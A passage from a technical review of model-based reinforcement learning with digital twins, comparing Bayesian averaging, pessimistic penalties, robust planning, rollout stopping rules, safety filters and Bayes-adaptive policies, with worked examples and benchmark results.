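In a second experiment, Ruah and colleagues used the twins to forecast how many packets the network would lose over the next one to ten slots. Both twins learned from 100 slots of random transmissions, but the forecasts were for a trained policy, which behaves differently. The Bayesian forecast used 100 rollouts of each of 20 sampled models, and the best-fit forecast used 100 rollouts of one model.

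The two twins were about equally accurate, but the best-fit twin's forecasts became overconfident further ahead. The Bayesian twin halved the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between forecasts' stated confidence and how often they are correct. It also used 20 times as many rollouts, which may explain some of the improvement, since random variation in a small sample can make the most frequent outcome look more likely than it is.

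A third experiment tested whether the twin could detect that one device had been disconnected. The Bayesian test raises an alarm when the drawn models disagree strongly about how probable the latest observations are, which is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. The best-fit test raises one when its single model gives the observations a low probability. These are the false-alarm rates when each test detects 75% of the disconnections:

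| Slots of training data | Bayesian twin | Best-fit twin |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 34% |
| 50 | 15% | 21% |

The advantage is modest, and even the better test would raise too many false alarms for an operator to act on each one. *Digital Twin-Based Multiple Access Optimization and Monitoring via Model-Driven Bayesian Learning* (Ruah, Simeone and Al-Hashimi, 2022), an earlier and shorter account of the same project, reported a wider gap, with false-alarm rates of 33% and 40% at 80% detection with 20 slots of data.

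The last experiment used the twin to decide which data to collect. In each of four rounds, the devices gathered five slots of data, either at random or with a policy that favored transmissions for which the drawn models predicted different results. This directed collection helped little in the first round, because the models' predictions differed on nearly everything. After the second round, control policies trained on the directed data delivered 18.5% more packets than those trained on random data. The gap then narrowed as both approached the best achievable performance. Directed collection could improve only the twin's model of the channel, because the devices' transmissions do not affect when new packets appear.

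#### How far the results carry over

The "real" network in all four experiments was a simulator, and the twin had the right structure from the start, so the study satisfies the second and third premises by design. A real radio channel would have interference and moving obstacles that the twin's equations might leave out. The system was also very small, with four devices that each had room for one packet, which left little room for the approximations that a larger twin would need.

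The two twins also had different priors. The Bayesian twin started each outcome with a count of 0.01, and the best-fit twin used 1.01, because its method needs a count above 1 to give a well-defined answer. At first sight, this could explain the difference in their results. But if an outcome with K alternatives in total has occurred n times in N trials, both twins give it an average probability of

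(n + 0.01)/(N + 0.01K)

This is the posterior mean for the Bayesian twin and the most probable value for the best-fit twin. The best-fit model is therefore exactly the average of the models in the Bayesian posterior. The gain in throughput probably comes from the spread of models around that average, and the different priors are unlikely to explain it.

A prior count of 0.01 is still a strong assumption, because it implies that each kind of transmission nearly always has the same result. Suppose two devices transmit together once, and one packet arrives. The Bayesian twin then assigns a 98% probability to the same result next time, when the true probability is 80%. A uniform prior, with counts of 1, would give 50%. The study does not compare different priors within the Bayesian twin, so it is unknown how much of the gain depends on this choice.

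### A collision missing from the records

Short records from this network can easily contain no example of three devices transmitting at once. All the packet stores start empty, and each pair produces at most one packet per slot, so this cannot happen in the first two slots. In each later slot, its probability under random transmission is at most 25%, so at least one ten-slot record in ten will not include it. The figures that follow are an original calculation from the channel's rules, and Ruah and colleagues do not report them.

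Three devices transmitting together could deliver zero, one, two or three packets. Neither twin has any records of this case, so both give each outcome a probability of 25% and predict 1.5 deliveries on average, while the true average is 0. Two devices transmitting together actually deliver 1.2 packets on average, but an optimiser that looks only one slot ahead would choose three devices in either twin.

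Averaging over models does not help here, because their average prediction for a single slot is the same as the best-fit twin's. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* shows more generally that when the reward of a one-step choice is linear in the unknown parameters, maximising the expected return is the same as maximising the return at the posterior mean.

The twins can give different answers over many slots. Suppose three devices hold one packet each and no new packets appear. Each delivery earns 1, the discount factor is 0.95, and both twins already have the correct probabilities for one and two transmissions. The Bayesian twin keeps each drawn model for a whole rollout. The returns of three policies are:

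| Policy | Best-fit twin | Bayesian twin | Real channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device transmits at a time | 2.85 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| Two transmit while two or more hold packets | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| Every device with a packet transmits | 2.89 | 2.27 | 0 |

The best-fit twin ranks the third policy first, although that policy never delivers a packet on the real channel. The Bayesian twin ranks it last and correctly ranks the best policy first.

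In the best-fit twin, a failed slot causes only a short delay, because the next slot has a new 75% chance of delivering a packet. The probability of ten failures in a row is about one in a million. In about a quarter of the models drawn for the Bayesian twin, however, transmission almost always fails when three devices transmit at once. Retrying in those models only leads to more collisions, so the Bayesian twin's overall probability of ten failures in a row is 23%.

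This protection depends on keeping the same drawn model from one slot to the next. If the twin drew a new one in every slot, the third policy would score 2.89 as before. Ruah and colleagues say only that they draw models "periodically" during training, so it is unclear how much persistent failure their policies encountered.

The ranking also depends on the prior. With a uniform prior, fewer of the drawn models fail almost every time, and the disastrous third policy's return in the Bayesian twin rises to 2.87. That puts it above taking turns, though still 0.01 below the policy with two transmissions.

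Keeping one model for the whole rollout makes no difference if a failure has no later consequences. Suppose every device received a fresh packet in each slot and discarded the old one. Nothing would carry over from slot to slot, and transmitting all three packets would score an average of 1.5 per slot in both twins, over any horizon. In the example with stored packets, the average is lower because a bad model can block deliveries indefinitely, while a good model can do no better than deliver the three packets at once.

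### PILCO and PETS

Two earlier methods made this kind of averaging well known in control. PILCO (2011) averaged over a Gaussian process posterior and the system's own noise. It calculated a policy's expected cost with formulas, using moment matching after each step, instead of sampling random rollouts. This approximation treats the model's errors at different steps as independent, so PILCO can understate the risk of a persistent failure like the repeated collisions.

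PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), introduced by Chua and colleagues in 2018, compared sequences of actions, rather than policies, by averaging over a small probabilistic ensemble. Of its two versions, only the one that kept the same network throughout a rollout could represent persistent failure.

### Averaging does not add caution

Keeping one model throughout a rollout can also make an uncertain policy look better. In the earlier example, a plant earns 1 per step until it breaks down permanently, and the effective horizon is 100 steps. Suppose a new operating mode has a breakdown risk of either 0 or 2% per step, and the posterior gives each value a probability of 50%.

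A single model with the average risk, 1%, predicts a return of about 50 for the new mode. The two plausible models predict 100 and 34, which average 67. If the current mode reliably earns 60, an operator will keep it when relying on the single model but switch to the new mode when averaging the two models' predictions.

Switching is better on average, since it raises the average return from 60 to 67. But each plant has only one true breakdown risk, and in half of such plants switching cuts the return from 60 to 34. The forecast of 67 is also 33 too high or too low for every plant. A company with a thousand plants might accept this risk of loss, since its gains would outweigh its losses. An operator with one plant, where a breakdown could injure someone, might prefer to value the new mode below its average, even though that would sometimes mean rejecting a better policy.

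## Penalising or excluding what the twin does not know

Correcting the twin afterwards cannot undo some failures, such as a seized compressor or an injured worker. Averaging a policy's performance across plausible models lets a large enough gain in one model outweigh such a failure in another.

One option is to keep averaging but add a penalty for failure. In the last example, the new operating mode averaged 67 and the current one 60. With a penalty of about 20 units per breakdown, on top of the lost output, the two modes score equally, and with any larger penalty the operator keeps the current one. This works if the operator can set the penalty and trust the probabilities. An operator who can do neither may prefer pessimism, which means valuing a policy below its predicted return where the model is uncertain.

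### Charging for uncertainty

In Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, pessimism takes the form of a charge on every simulated step:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates the twin's error when the controller takes action a in state s, and λ converts that estimate into units of reward. A policy can still take an uncertain action if the predicted gain exceeds the penalty.

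The guarantee assumes that u is at least as large as the twin's error for every state and action, where the error is the total variation distance between the twin's next-state distribution and the real one. A wrong prediction puts the simulated plant in the wrong next state, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the returns from two states can differ by at most the effective horizon, h. Setting λ = γh therefore covers the worst case, so a policy's penalised return is never higher than its real return.

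The bound can be very loose. For example, a single model might put the new mode's breakdown risk at 1% when the real risk is either 0 or 2%, so the model's error is 0.01. With an effective horizon of 100 steps, λ is 99 and the penalty is 0.99 per step, out of a reward of 1. This lowers the mode's predicted return from 50 to 0.5, which is a valid lower bound because the real return is either 100 or 34, but is useless for choosing a policy. A penalty of 0.33 would have lowered the predicted return to 34, the smaller of the two real returns. The penalty is too large because the formula counts a breakdown as a loss of 100 units, when a plant with the 2% risk has only 34 left to lose.

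The same assumption also limits how much better any other policy could have been. For every policy π,

real return of the chosen policy ≥ real return of π − 2λε(π)

where ε(π) is the discounted sum of u along π's rollouts in the twin. The chosen policy's real return is at least its penalised return, which is at least π's penalised return, because the optimiser preferred it. The twin may have underestimated π by as much as λε(π), and the charge takes off the same amount again, which gives the factor of 2.

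If π is the existing controller, ε(π) should be small, since the records come from that controller. The new policy should therefore do at least about as well as the old one. The inequality also shows that caution can rule out a better policy. A policy that would really earn 5 units more than its rivals can still be passed over if its 2λε(π) is above 5, and the operator will never learn what it would have earned.

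The twin's true error is unknown, so the practical version of MOPO uses the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts in its place. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this "lacks theoretical guarantees", and they treat λ as a setting to tune. The substitute also mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty, so it would penalise a wind turbine's control policy in gusts that the records cover well. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, adapt the method to real robots and penalise epistemic uncertainty instead.

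A penalised policy can still go beyond recorded behaviour. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, the records came from a simulated four-legged robot learning to run straight ahead, and the new task was to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The best recorded run would have scored 2,312 on the new task. The penalised policy scored 2,531 on average, and the same algorithm without the penalty scored 14.

### Treating the unknown as a failure

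Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, draw a hard line instead. They call a state-action pair known if they can guarantee that the twin's error there is at most α, and unknown otherwise. An unknown pair sends the rollout to an artificial state called HALT, which it never leaves:

- next state = HALT if (s, a) is unknown, and the twin's prediction otherwise
- reward = −κ in HALT, and r(s, a) everywhere else

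In practice, they train four networks and measure the largest distance between any two of their predictions for a state-action pair. The pair counts as unknown if that distance exceeds a threshold.

With κ set to 1, the return for the new operating mode changes abruptly at α = 0.01. If α is below 0.01, the mode is unknown, so it earns 1 for the first step and −1 for every later step, a total of −98. If α is 0.01 or more, the mode is known and keeps its full predicted return of 50. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has an advantage here because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar conditions.

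*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that ending a rollout at an uncertain transition, with no reward afterwards, is equivalent to planning with a HALT state worth 0. This is pessimistic when rewards are positive. But in the chiller plants that Luo and colleagues controlled, the reward was the negative of the energy used. A HALT state worth 0 would therefore be better than continuing to run the plant under any policy, and the optimiser would favour policies that reach it. The penalty has to make HALT at least as bad as any outcome in the plant.

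With that condition met, a policy's pessimistic return can exceed its real return only by an amount proportional to α. But Kidambi and colleagues show that, when rewards lie between −1 and 1, the method can undervalue a good policy by up to 2h times the average of γᵀ, where T is the number of steps before the policy first takes an unknown action. With an effective horizon h of 100 steps, this limit is 1.3 units if the first unknown action comes after 500 steps, but 121 units, more than half the full range of returns, if it comes after 50.

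Some of this loss is unavoidable. Kidambi and colleagues construct systems in which no method that learns only from the records can match the best policy. With a discount factor of 0.99, the shortfall can be at least 1.2 units for every such method, even when the best policy spends only 0.2% of its time on unrecorded actions. MOReL may lose more than this minimum, because it can treat a pair as unknown when the twin is accurate there but nobody can confirm it.

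Their experiments on simulated robots also clearly show exploitation. Without the halt state, the policy's real return rose at first and then, on three of the four robots, often collapsed after a few hundred rounds of improvement. With the halt state, learning was much steadier, and the return in the pessimistic model never rose far above the real return.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

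A robust Markov decision process replaces the single set of transition probabilities with a set M of candidates. The operator chooses the policy with the best worst case:

choose π to maximise the minimum of J_T(π) over all T in M

The worst candidate gives 34 for the new operating mode, so the operator stays with the current mode, which gives 60. In half of such plants this avoids a loss of 26 units, and in the other half it misses a gain of 40.

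Traditionally, engineers specify M in advance, for example as a range of friction values. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, take it from the data instead. Their set contains every model that stays close to the best-fit model on the recorded steps, which they define as

average over the records of (total variation distance from the best-fit model)² ≤ ξ

The condition does not limit what a model predicts for unrecorded states and actions, so the worst case there can be very bad. If the real system is in the set, each policy's worst-case return is a lower bound on its real return. Theoretical work that Rigter and colleagues build on also bounds how much worse the chosen policy can perform than any other policy. This second bound is tight for comparisons with policies that stay near the records and looser for policies that move further from them.

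Searching the whole set is impractical, so the RAMBO algorithm turns the twin into an opponent:

1. Fit an ensemble to the records in the usual way.
2. Run short rollouts and adjust the policy to raise its predicted return.
3. Adjust the twin to minimise λ × predicted return − log-likelihood of the records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

On recorded steps the likelihood dominates, so the twin keeps fitting the data. Elsewhere nothing opposes the first term, so the twin's predictions drift towards outcomes that are bad for the policy. The algorithm needs no uncertainty estimate, which Rigter and colleagues count as an advantage because such estimates can be unreliable for neural networks. But λ now controls how far the predictions shift against the policy, and the algorithm never checks whether the real system is still among the models considered.

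A worst case also ignores how probable each model is. For the pump that restarted in two trials out of two, the worst case over all restart probabilities is that it never restarts again. A Bayesian twin can leave out the least favourable 5% of the posterior, which raises the worst-case restart probability to 37%, or to 87% after 20 successes in 20 trials. The method therefore becomes less cautious as data accumulate, but it ignores a 5% chance that the true probability is lower.

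### What the early benchmarks measured

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers compared these methods mainly on D4RL, a collection of fixed datasets from simulated robots. Pessimism usually helped. Yu and colleagues' penalised method beat the same algorithm without the penalty on 11 of 12 datasets. Rigter and colleagues' method scored a total of 826 over 12 datasets with the adversarial twin and 694 without it, although on some datasets it did best with no adversarial training.

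These scores are dated, and they were never a reliable guide to which form of caution is best. For one walking dataset, Rigter and colleagues list a score of −0.2 for MOPO. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists 84.1 for the same method and the same kind of data. The gap presumably comes from differences in tuning and code. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that MOReL's published code omits the HALT state and uses a noticeably different penalty from the one in the MOReL paper.

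Sims and colleagues raise a more serious objection, which concerns what the penalties were correcting. If their purpose is to offset the twin's errors, a twin without errors should need no penalty and should produce the best policies of all. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned twin with the true simulator. With no model error, the uncertainty is zero and every penalty vanishes, so all the penalty methods built on the same training procedure become one algorithm. These are average scores over three datasets per robot, with MOBILE, a leading penalty method, alongside the repair that Sims and colleagues propose, called RAVL:

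| Robot | MOBILE, learned twin | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned twin | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 85 | 76 | 85 | 88 |
| Hopper | 108 | 32 | 101 | 103 |
| Walker2d | 98 | 8 | 95 | 97 |

The penalty method's score fell by more than 80% on five of the nine datasets when the twin became perfect, but it barely changed on two of the HalfCheetah datasets.

### Values at states that training never reaches

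The cause is how these methods use short rollouts. Because errors compound, the algorithm starts from a recorded state, simulates only a few steps, and uses a network, Q(s, a), to estimate the return from there on. As in fitted Q-evaluation, training moves Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′). Using one estimate to train another is called bootstrapping.

Suppose a robot's recorded positions lie between 0 and 10 metres, it moves at most 1 metre per step, and each rollout lasts five steps. The robot can get beyond 14 metres only on the last step, so such a position appears in the training data as a next state, s′, but never as a starting point, s. Sims and colleagues call these positions edge-of-reach states. The algorithm uses their estimated values but never corrects them. If the network estimates the value of position 15 at 500 when the true value is at most 20, the estimate for position 14 soon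 rises to nearly 500, then the estimate for position 13, and the policy learns to move towards the edge.

They reproduced the failure in a small two-dimensional world with perfect dynamics, using rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30. The final policy ignored the rewards and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. Supplying the correct values at only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states sampled in training, fixed the failure. On the benchmark, the twin's predicted rewards could not account for the runaway value estimates, because they stayed below 10 and would have had to be around 10⁸.

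RAVL (reach-aware value learning) trains several value networks and uses the lowest estimate in each update:

Qₙ(s, a) ← r + γ × minimum over i of Qᵢ(s′, a′)

The networks disagree most at states none of them was trained on, so taking their minimum lowers the value estimates there. This still penalises epistemic uncertainty, but in the value estimates rather than in the twin's transitions.

The older penalties probably worked partly by accident. The twin's uncertainty tends to be high far from the records, where most edge-of-reach states lie, and Sims and colleagues found that the two kinds of penalty rise and fall together. Some of the harm researchers blamed on model error therefore came from bootstrapping. The theorems behind pessimism still hold because they assume full-length rollouts, but the benchmark scores are weaker support for them than they appeared to be.

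The objection also has limits. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that learned models are very accurate on these benchmarks, so the edge-of-reach effect dominates there. A twin built from sparse plant records could suffer from both model error and the edge-of-reach effect. MOReL's collapsing policies are still fair evidence of exploitation, since Kidambi and colleagues trained them with a different kind of algorithm, which may depend less on bootstrapping. Longer rollouts leave fewer states at the edge, and Ni and colleagues run theirs for several hundred steps and drop the penalty.

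### Stopping a rollout when the twin becomes unreliable

Long rollouts are useful only while the twin stays accurate. The largest possible overestimate of a policy's return, C in the definition of exploitation, depends on the length of the rollouts and the twin's worst one-step error in the region they visit. Shortening every rollout lowers C but makes the policy short-sighted. In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) instead restrict the region that rollouts can visit. They compare the ensemble's predictions in pairs and stop a rollout when it leaves the region where the disagreement is below a threshold.

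Small errors can still add up inside the region. Infoprop, the rollout method that Frauenknecht and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore adds a running total. For one state variable, each step works as follows:

1. Every network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The program combines them into one mean, m, and one variance, V, giving more weight to networks with small variances.
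2. It measures the disagreement, D, as the average squared distance between the networks' means and m.
3. It draws a value x from one randomly chosen network and moves it towards m. The new centre is m + K(x − m), where K = V/(V + D).
4. It draws the next state from a normal distribution with that centre and a variance of (1 − K)V.
5. The entropy of the distribution in step 4 measures how much information about the real system the step has lost. The rollout stops if this entropy exceeds one threshold, or if its sum since the start exceeds another.

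For the earlier pair of predictions, 20 °C and 24 °C with a variance of 1 each, m is 22, V is 1, D is 4 and K is 0.2. If the program draws 24.5, the new centre is 22.5 and the variance in step 4 is 0.8. Over many draws, the simulated temperature has a variance of 1, which is only the aleatoric part of the total of 5. If the networks had predicted 21.9 and 22.1, the variance in step 4 would have been 0.01, and the step would have lost very little information.

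The correction treats the networks' predictions as noisy measurements of the same true value. This is reasonable when the predictions nearly agree, but doubtful in the first case, where the rollout would centre on 22 °C although neither network predicts that temperature. The correction therefore relies on the thresholds to end such rollouts early. The method also does not detect errors that all the networks share.

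Unlike sending a rollout to HALT, stopping it discards the uncertain step without giving it a bad value. The learning algorithm still needs an estimate of what would have come next, so edge-of-reach states could arise here too. The risk is probably smaller when the real system keeps running, since new rollouts can start from the states it visits, but Sims and colleagues leave the online case to future work.

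### A robot that learned to race

In *Learning to Race in Minutes*, Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026) tried Infoprop on the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that falls over without constant correction. They used no physics simulator. A person first drove the robot around a track with a joystick for one minute while a model-predictive controller, which plans ahead with a model at every step, kept it balanced. The program then repeatedly fitted the ensemble on a computing cluster, trained a policy in it, and ran that policy on the robot to gather more data. The policy set the motor torques directly.

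The robot completed its first lap after six minutes of real driving and reached its best performance after 11 minutes. It then averaged 0.5 metres per second, compared with 0.15 under the joystick and model-predictive controller, and its top speed was 0.97, compared with 0.33. It had learned to take fast corners in a controlled slide, which would be hard to reproduce in a physics-based simulator.

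This result comes from real hardware, unlike most of the evidence on pessimism. But it comes from a single training run, and the earlier controller was not designed for racing, so the comparison is better evidence of fast learning than of superior control. Subhasish and colleagues also did not repeat the run without the stopping rules, so we don't know how much the rules contributed. Unlike a small robot, a chiller plant cannot be allowed to fail while its controller learns.

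### Overriding unsafe actions

The data-centre software of Zhang and colleagues contains a safety filter, which replaces a dangerous action with the nearest acceptable one, but it checks each action in a single best-fit twin. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train a filter that avoids uncertain regions as well as failures. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, repeats a cycle:

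1. Fit an ensemble to the data collected so far.
2. Train the filter in simulated rollouts until it passes a test.
3. Train the control policy with the filter in place, and run both on the system to collect new data.

In each state, the filter divides the possible actions into a permitted side and a forbidden side. With a single action scaled from −1 to 1, it might permit only values of at least 0.5. If the policy proposes 0.2, the filter replaces it with 0.5. During training, the filter receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the system is safe and the ensemble's predictions are certain. If either condition fails, the rollout ends with a penalty equal to the effective horizon. A separate term rewards the filter for forbidding as little as possible. As data accumulate, the region where predictions are certain grows and the filter permits more actions.

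The filter's predicted return also gives a lower bound on the average time before the system fails or leaves the region where the twin's predictions are certain. With an effective horizon of 100 steps, returns range from −100 to 100, and a return of 90 implies an average of at least 298 steps. Some runs may still fail early, and the bound holds only in the twin.

Eisele and colleagues report that their method reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with established safe-learning methods on two simulated systems: a cart that balances a pole while moving to a target, and a walking robot. Their main caveat is that safety in the twin carries over to the real system only as far as the twin is accurate throughout the region it treats as certain. The method offers no rigorous guarantee, and it needs some initial data from the system to build the first filter.

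Frauenknecht and colleagues describe an alternative called UPSi, which plans ahead at every step instead of training a filter. It allows an action if it can find a continuation that respects the safety limits and stays in regions where the ensemble's uncertainty is low. Otherwise, it changes the action. A simplified version substantially reduced failures during training.

### Bounding the probability of harm

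In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply worst-case reasoning to a single action. They propose a guardrail for AI agents in general that would block an action if the probability of harm might exceed a set limit. The relevant probability depends on the true hypothesis about the world, and nobody knows which hypothesis is true. Averaging over the posterior can underestimate the probability of harm, because a true hypothesis that predicts disaster may have a low posterior probability.

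Their solution is to look for a hypothesis that is cautious but still plausible. When the data are independent draws from one distribution, the guardrail finds the hypothesis τ that maximises

P(τ | data) × P(harm | action, τ)

and uses that hypothesis's probability of harm as the bound. Once the true hypothesis has become the most probable one, the bound is valid. Any hypothesis that beats the true one on this product has a lower posterior probability, so it must predict a higher probability of harm.

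The records of a controlled plant are not independent draws, since each state depends on the one before. For this case, Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of harm by its highest value over a set of plausible hypotheses. In a simplified version, the set contains every hypothesis whose posterior probability is above δ times the prior probability of the true one. The true hypothesis drops out only if misleading data reduce its posterior probability to δ times its prior or less, and the probability that this ever happens is at most δ. The bound therefore holds at every step with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

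The result needs several assumptions. The true hypothesis must be among those considered and have a prior probability above zero, and the operator needs a lower bound on that probability to set the cut-off. The computer must have the exact posterior and search it for the plausible hypothesis under which harm is most likely, which is far from feasible for a large neural network. Every hypothesis must also give a definite probability of harm, so someone has to define the harm first.

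The bound can also be too cautious to use. With 1,000 hypotheses that start out equally probable and δ at 1%, the set keeps any hypothesis with a posterior probability above 0.001%, and among so many, one that predicts harm may remain for a long time. Even two hypotheses can cause a deadlock. In the operating-mode example, with δ at 1%, the guardrail could discard the hypothesis of a 2% risk only after about 260 steps in the new mode without a breakdown. If its limit is 1% per step, it blocks the first of those steps, so the twin never gets the data that could show the mode to be safe.

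## Learning more while the real system runs

Data from the running system can break a deadlock of this kind in two ways. The policy can use its observations to infer which plausible model is right and adjust its actions, without any change to the twin. This can take effect within a few steps, but the policy can only adapt to situations that its training models covered. Alternatively, engineers can refit the twin to the new data and compute a new policy, which is slower but corrects the models themselves.

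### Planning to learn

Suppose a plant's current mode earns 0.6 per step. A new mode earns either 1 or 0.1 per step, with equal probability, and one step in it is enough to find out which. With an effective horizon of 100 steps, three policies have these returns:

| Policy | New mode earns 1 | New mode earns 0.1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the current mode | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Always use the new mode | 100 | 10 | 55 |
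| Try the new mode once, then keep the better one | 100 | 59.5 | 80 |

An operator who must commit to one mode should stay with the current one. The third policy is much better on average, because a bad trial lowers the return by half a unit and a good one raises it by 40. A worst-case planner would still reject the trial, because it lowers the worst return from 60 to 59.5.

The third policy needs memory. The plant's sensor readings may be the same before and after the trial, so a rule based only on the current state cannot take into account whether the trial has happened or how it went. The policy has to store this information as a belief, which is a probability for each plausible model. The belief starts as the posterior from the records, and each new step updates it just as another recorded step would.

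A Bayes-adaptive decision problem treats the belief as part of the state. For the pump with two successful restarts in two trials, the state includes the counts of successes and failures, (2, 0), and the chance that the next restart succeeds is 75%. A success would change the counts to (3, 0) and the chance to 80%, while a failure would change them to (2, 1) and 60%. Because the planner can predict how the belief will change, it will try an uncertain action when the likely benefit to later decisions exceeds the immediate loss.

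Equivalently, the state can be defined as the pair (s, m), where m is the true model. The model never changes during a run, and the policy observes only s. *Reflect-then-Plan* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an epistemic partially observable decision problem, because only the identity of the true model is hidden from the policy. The objective is the posterior expected return, as in plain averaging over models, but the policy may now depend on everything observed so far.

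Exact solutions are feasible only for small problems. With two actions and two possible results per step, ten steps can produce about a million histories, and the best action may differ for each one. Methods for larger systems have to approximate the belief, the planning or both.

### A policy trained on a hundred plausible plants

NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian", is the algorithm that Ni and colleagues tested with ensembles of different sizes. It never calculates a belief. It trains a neural network with memory to act well in many plausible plants without being told which one it is in:

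1. Train 100 networks on the fixed records to serve as plausible models.
2. Pick a random moment in the records, along with everything recorded earlier in the same run, and draw one of the 100 networks.
3. Let the policy control that network's simulated plant from that moment on. Its memory can span a whole run of up to 1,000 steps.
4. Stop when the run ends, or when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest value found anywhere in the records.
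5. Use the recorded and simulated data to improve the policy and its estimates of future returns, then repeat from step 2.

The policy can get more reward in training if it uses early results to infer which network it is interacting with. On the real system, its weights stay fixed and only its memory changes. The method doesn't penalise uncertainty, neither in training nor on the real system.

Ni and colleagues show this effect in a small test with one recorded and one unrecorded option. A policy with a large enough uncertainty penalty always takes the recorded option, while the Bayesian policy briefly tries the unrecorded one. The Bayesian policy does slightly worse than the penalised policy when the unrecorded option is worse, and much better when that option is better.

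#### Why the rollouts are long

Without a penalty, the runaway value estimates that Sims and colleagues traced to short rollouts become a serious problem. NEUBAY's answer is to make the rollouts longer. The estimated value of the starting point is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} + γᴴQ

H is the length of the rollout, and Q is the network's estimate of the rewards after it. If γ = 0.99 and Q is 500 units too high, the error adds 475 units to the estimate for the starting point with a rollout of 5 steps, 263 with 64 steps, and 3 with 512. A longer rollout replaces more of the network's estimate with simulated rewards, which helps as long as the simulated rewards are more accurate.

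Ni and colleagues had to add layer normalisation to keep the networks' predictions accurate for hundreds of steps. Layer normalisation rescales a network's internal signals to a fixed overall size before the network makes its prediction. This limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so its total drift grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. In one test without layer normalisation, the predicted states began to grow uncontrollably after about ten steps.

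The stopping rule had a large effect. On 12 datasets of simulated walking and running robots, the average score was 80.1 when rollouts stopped only at the highest disagreement in the records. Lowering the threshold to a level that 1% of the recorded steps exceed cut the score to 45.1, and lowering it to a level that 10% exceed cut it to 22.5. The stricter rules trust the twin less, but they also shorten the rollouts, and in the runs that collapsed, the value estimates were far above the returns that the policies earned.

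With the loosest rule, a quarter of the rollouts exceeded a length that ranged from about 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. The usual practice had been to keep rollouts to a few steps, as Janner and colleagues did.

#### Where it wins and loses

Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with leading pessimistic methods on 33 fixed datasets, all from simulated robots:

| Tasks | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
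|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, first benchmark (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking and running, second benchmark (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robotic hand (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Maze navigation (6) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The last two rows compare NEUBAY only with model-based methods. It is behind in every row, so the averages do not support dropping pessimism in general. It still achieved the best mean score so far on seven datasets, although only three of these gains were statistically significant.

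Coverage explains much of the pattern. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets recorded from poor controllers, on 5 of 7 with medium-quality control and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with medium-quality control and narrow coverage. The narrow-coverage result is discouraging for twins of plants such as Luo and colleagues' chillers, whose records were also narrow.

Further tests removed the policy's memory or restored an uncertainty penalty. The hand and maze rows leave out datasets on which the scores were zero:

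| Tasks | Full method | No memory | Small penalty | Large penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, first benchmark (12) | 80.1 | 75.8 | 79.8 | 57.4 |
| Walking and running, second benchmark (9) | 64.7 | 66.8 | 61.5 | 42.5 |
| Robotic hand (3) | 42.2 | 36.4 | 33.7 | 34.1 |
| Maze navigation (4) | 43.2 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 12.0 |

Memory was essential in the mazes but made little difference in the walking and running tasks, where the policy without it did slightly better on the second benchmark. Most of NEUBAY's performance on those tasks therefore seems to come from the long rollouts and large ensemble, not from adapting during operation. This makes sense if the networks already make very similar predictions about how the robot moves, leaving little to infer.

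Results also differ widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On one dataset for a one-legged robot, NEUBAY scored 54.2 without a penalty and 105.8 with one, close to the score of the best pessimistic method. Adding a penalty also raised scores substantially on two other datasets, but each of the three needed a different penalty.

That creates a practical difficulty for both NEUBAY and competing methods. Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings separately for each dataset by running the finished policies in the true environment and keeping the settings that performed best. An operator with only a fixed set of records cannot do this. Ni and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest testing the settings on models drawn from the posterior instead, but that would reintroduce any error the models share.

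#### A theorem about coverage

Ni and colleagues also prove that the Bayesian approach can beat worst-case planning. Their proof uses a ratio that measures how much harder it is to predict a policy's behaviour than to predict the recorded data. For each plausible model, the ratio is the average squared error on the states and actions the policy would visit, divided by the average squared error on the recorded ones. The error is the total variation distance between the model and the real system.

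Worst-case planning depends on the largest ratio, across the models, of squared error along the policy's path to squared error on the records. The Bayesian version averages both errors over the posterior before taking the ratio, so the result can never exceed the largest individual ratio. Suppose model A has a squared error of 0.02 along the path and 0.01 on the records, a ratio of 2. Model B has a squared error of 0.04 along the path but matches the records exactly, so its ratio is infinite. If the two models are equally probable, the Bayesian ratio is 0.03/0.005 = 6.

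By the theorem, for any discount factor above 0.5, there is a dataset, a set of models and a posterior for which the Bayesian policy earns more on the real system with positive probability. The guaranteed margin grows with the difference between the square roots of the worst-case and Bayesian ratios. The true model must be one that is possible under the posterior.

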